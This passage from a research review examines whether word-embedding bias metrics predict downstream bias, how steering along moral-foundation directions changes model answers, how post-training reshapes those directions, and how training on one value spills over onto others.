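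The researchers needed many sets of vectors with different amounts of bias, so they trained word2vec and fastText vectors and then raised or lowered the bias in two ways. In the first, they removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that either fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or contradicted one. In the second, they moved the finished vectors closer together or further apart. After each change they measured WEAT again, trained the program on the new vectors and measured the gap in its performance between groups.

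The researchers found no relationship between WEAT and a program's bias that held across programs, languages and types of vector. For pronouns, the two had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec vectors but none with fastText. For English hate speech, the gap in the share of hateful tweets caught tended to rise with WEAT when the researchers adjusted the vectors after training, and to fall as WEAT rose when they edited the training text. For gender bias in Spanish, they found no positive correlation in any condition.

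On the English tweets, fastText and word2vec also gave opposite results before any modification. With fastText, the program's flags were correct 10 percentage points more often for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, but with word2vec they were correct 4 points less often. A forecast based on the tweets' word counts would have been the same for both.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two measures had been testing different things. One of the standard WEAT tests compares mathematics with the arts, whereas the pronoun test uses occupations such as physician and secretary. They therefore took their word lists from the tests of the programs. For pronouns, the lists contained the occupations in the test sentences, plus "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they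 used PMI to find words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets from or about each group, then chose among them by hand. They also generated 45 sets of vectors, more than twice as many as in the earlier study.

| Program and type of bias | Correlation with standard WEAT lists | Correlation with matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
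| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For pronouns, matching the lists raised the correlation from almost zero to a high value. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to decide which vectors to modify, so they changed two things at once. The high correlations therefore show that moving the vectors for "physician" and "he" changes how a program links those words, but not that WEAT would predict which of several unmodified sets of vectors will lead to the most biased program. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program did better on stereotyped sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

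Matching the lists hardly helped with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the program's decision depends on the whole text. Most moral judgements resemble judging hate speech more than linking a pronoun to an occupation. A test of whether "loyal" lies near pleasant words may predict how a model fills a gap in a sentence about loyalty, but it is probably much worse at predicting whether the model would advise someone to report a friend's fraud.

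Both studies used word vectors and small programs. The evidence for language models is also mixed. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), some earlier studies found little correlation between internal and applied bias after fine-tuning, while others found stronger associations when they prompted models or had them write summaries. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that biases carry over from pretrained models to prompted tasks when researchers measure both with the same metric. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that links between groups and social status do not reliably predict biased decisions. Using the same metric therefore seems necessary for predicting behaviour, but it may not be enough.

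### Steering along moral directions

Correlations can't show whether a model uses a moral direction, so steering is a better test. Yu and colleagues steered their seven base models and the assistant versions along the directions for the five foundations. They gave each model a moral questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5 and averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. A model that gives "3" and "4" a probability of 50% each scores 3.5.

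They added each direction to the hidden state at the end of the question, at strengths from −0.20 to 0.20. A strength of 0.20 means the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical hidden state at that layer. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose roughly linearly with the strength, so negative strengths lowered it.

The changes were mostly modest. The slope was 1.42 for the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the strongest setting raised a score by about 0.28 points. In this model, care was the easiest foundation to steer, and authority had less than a fifth of its slope. The success rate of 68 out of 70 is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope among those where the response was close to linear. Steering with random directions and choosing layers in the same way would show how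 often steering succeeds by chance.

A more serious problem is that they measured each direction's effect only on its own foundation. A direction that raised the model's ratings of everything would pass this test for all five foundations. A stricter test would check whether the care direction raises care ratings more than the authority direction does. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) applies this kind of test to ethical frameworks, and the result in its title suggests that moral steering can be much less specific than it looks.

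A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Yu and colleagues computed a direction running from authority to care and measured its effect on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values, after subtracting each model's average rating. In theory, moving towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The researchers also scored two broader groups of values, which largely repeat these four. The change had the predicted sign in 76% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Theory also predicts that models should become more liberal, but only 4 of the 14 did so on a question about political views. Several assistants hardly changed their answer, perhaps because post-training had taught them not to express political views.

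Yu and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the model represents related values together. The results also mean that a developer who tries to make a model more caring may, as a side effect, make it less respectful of tradition. Steering did little damage to general knowledge. At strengths up to 0.20, accuracy on a broad set of exam questions fell by at most 2.25 percentage points across the 11 models tested. One of those models started at 26%, barely better than guessing among four answers, so its result is uninformative. The researchers did not comprehensively measure side effects on refusals, toxicity or social bias.

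They also steered four models with the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to each foundation's direction. In 17 of 20 cases, these features changed the answers more than the direction itself did. In the Llama assistant, the features had a clear effect on loyalty and authority, which the ordinary directions barely changed, but they also reduced its exam score by about 3.4 points. The directions that best summarize moral text may therefore not be the ones that most affect a model's answers. Similarly, when Abootorabi and colleagues adjusted value directions to change a model's answers, those directions no longer resembled the Schwartz circle. An accurate forecast of the average directions could still miss much of what controls behaviour.

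The angle between two directions also does not reliably predict the side effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the directions explained at most 23% of these effects. One reason is that the effects were often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The angle is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. The study found that side effects can be forecast before steering, but not from similarity alone.

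### How post-training changes the directions

A forecast from the pretraining corpus applies to the base model, but most people use a post-trained assistant. The base models that Yu and colleagues studied already have directions for all five moral foundations. Post-training changes how far apart moral and non-moral Reddit posts lie along these directions, and the changes differ between model families.

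After post-training, the gap for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gaps for all five foundations shrank, by between 0.09 and 0.34. No gap in Llama-3.1-70B changed by more than 0.14. The Llama directions also became more consistent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of layers at which moral posts scored lower than non-moral ones fell from 33% to 4%.

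The increases are better evidence than the decreases, because the researchers compared each pair of models at the layer where the base model had its largest gap. A gap chosen for its size tends to be smaller in a second measurement, even if post-training has no effect. But the steering results, for which they chose the layers separately, show the same pattern. The slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, while the Qwen assistants were between two and four times harder to steer than their base models.

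The effects on other values changed just as unevenly between base model and assistant. Steering the Mistral base model from authority towards care moved none of the seven outcomes (the six value scores and the political question) in the predicted direction, but steering the assistant moved all seven as predicted. In Qwen2.5-32B, the number fell from seven in the base model to three in the assistant.

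The two models in each of these pairs share a pretraining corpus, so a forecast from that corpus would be the same for both. Adding the post-training text would barely change the counts, because it is a tiny fraction of the whole. The forecast would need a separate estimate of how post-training changes each direction.

Such an estimate is hard to make from these results, because the families differ in both their pretraining corpus and their post-training. The directions may have grown stronger in Llama and weaker in Qwen because the developers trained their assistants differently, or because the base models responded differently to similar training. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving several base models the same post-training and one base model several kinds. Measuring the angle between a direction in the base model and the corresponding one in the assistant would also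 help, because two different directions can separate moral posts equally well.

### Which other values change

Developers usually change a model's values by training rather than steering. Training on one value can affect others, and a useful theory of value geometry should predict which ones. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Andy Liu and colleagues measured these effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as "giving honest, constructive feedback on creative work".

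Researchers took four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and trained two copies of each model for each of 49 values. They trained one copy with DPO on 4,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and the other with supervised training on 5,000 responses that express the value. They then tested the resulting 392 models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values from a set of 66 conflict, and used a language model to grade how well each response supported each value.

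The spillover from one value to another is the proportion of the possible improvement in the second value that training on the first achieves. Suppose a model scores 0.40 for resisting pressure to agree with a crowd, and 0.55 after training on honest creative feedback. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the spillover is 0.25. If its score had fallen to 0.30, it would have lost 0.10 of its original 0.40, and the spillover would be −0.25.

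Training on one value had large spillover effects on the others. With DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18, ignoring sign, on the others. In the worst case, a value lost 79% of its original score.

The researchers then tried to predict the spillover before training on the values. One method used a sentence encoder to compare the values' written descriptions, but the similarities had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the spillover. In another method, the starting model wrote responses that supported or opposed each value, and the researchers computed a concept direction, or value vector, from the model's hidden states. The best methods that used hidden states reached a correlation of 0.45.

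A similarity score could not have predicted spillover perfectly, because each pair of values has only one score, while spillover can differ by direction. For example, training on honest feedback might raise resistance to the crowd by 0.25, while training on resistance might raise honest feedback by only 0.05. To find the limit, Liu and colleagues replaced the two spillover numbers for each pair with a single shared number and compared the results with the originals. The correlation averaged 0.89, which would account for 79% of the variation in how the pairs rank. The best methods' correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20%, or about a quarter of what a similarity score could.

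Word counts might still succeed where the written descriptions failed. Each description is a single phrase of 10 to 25 words, and phrases on the same topic can recommend different things. For example, under one value the assistant should point out bugs beyond the user's request, and under another it should fix only the issue requested. The same type of encoder made substantially better predictions from the supporting and opposing responses than from the descriptions. Much of the useful information was therefore in the text of the responses, although hidden states still gave better predictions.

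The geometry also predicted how well models kept to their values under pressure. Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the model's values into a conversation, had the user ask for more, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on sets with more similar value vectors returned more often, with a correlation of 0.43. When the researchers measured similarity from the descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant. However, sets with high similarity may contain more values that are easy to maintain.

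These methods forecast what fine-tuning will do, but not from the corpus. The successful ones need a pretrained model to write the responses and supply the hidden states. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes a forecast made after fine-tuning. It predicts how often a fine-tuned model shows a trait in new situations from how often it shows the trait in situations like those in its training. The researchers convert both rates to positions on a normal curve and fit a straight line. If the line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.5, a trait that appears 84% of the time in familiar situations (one standard deviation above the mean) should appear 50% of the time in new ones.

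In the same study, how far unsafe behaviour spread after fine-tuning depended on the depth of the layers that were fine-tuned. Steering did not reproduce this pattern, and had its strongest effect in the middle layers. A direction that changes a model's answers when added to its activations may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will learn from new documents.

### A shared pattern across models

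Liu and colleagues found one result that does suggest a role for the corpus. They calculated the similarity of every pair of value vectors for each of the eight combinations of base model and training method, and the average correlation between combinations was 0.84. Largely the same values were similar in two models from different developers, and the web text that both models learned from is an obvious possible source.

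But the models also wrote their responses under the same instructions, which a Gemini model had produced for each value. If the instructions for two values require similar behaviour, the responses and their hidden states may be similar in any competent model. Hu and colleagues found that base models also agree about ordinary concepts, and that this agreement depends on more than which words appear together. So if the similarities between models come from their training text, grammar, arguments and stories could contribute as well as word counts.

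The spillover depended more on the method and data used in the later training than on which of these four models the researchers started with. Results correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 between different models trained by the same method, but at only 0.58 to 0.69 between different methods, even when the base model was the same. The agreement within a method may be partly artificial, because one Qwen model helped to select or write the training data, wrote the test scenarios and graded the answers.

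Spillover measured on an older model would be a much better guide than the similarity of value vectors for someone planning to train a new model in the same way. It would be less useful for predicting the effects of a different corpus, because it does not show what in the text made two values similar.

The test proposed for the moral foundations, which uses word vectors calculated from Olmo's training text, could also show whether word counts explain this shared pattern. A researcher would apply it to one fixed set of supporting and opposing responses. Word counts would explain most of the agreement between Olmo and Qwen if the similarities calculated from these vectors matched those in each model about as well as the two models match each other, and much better than similarities from random word vectors did.
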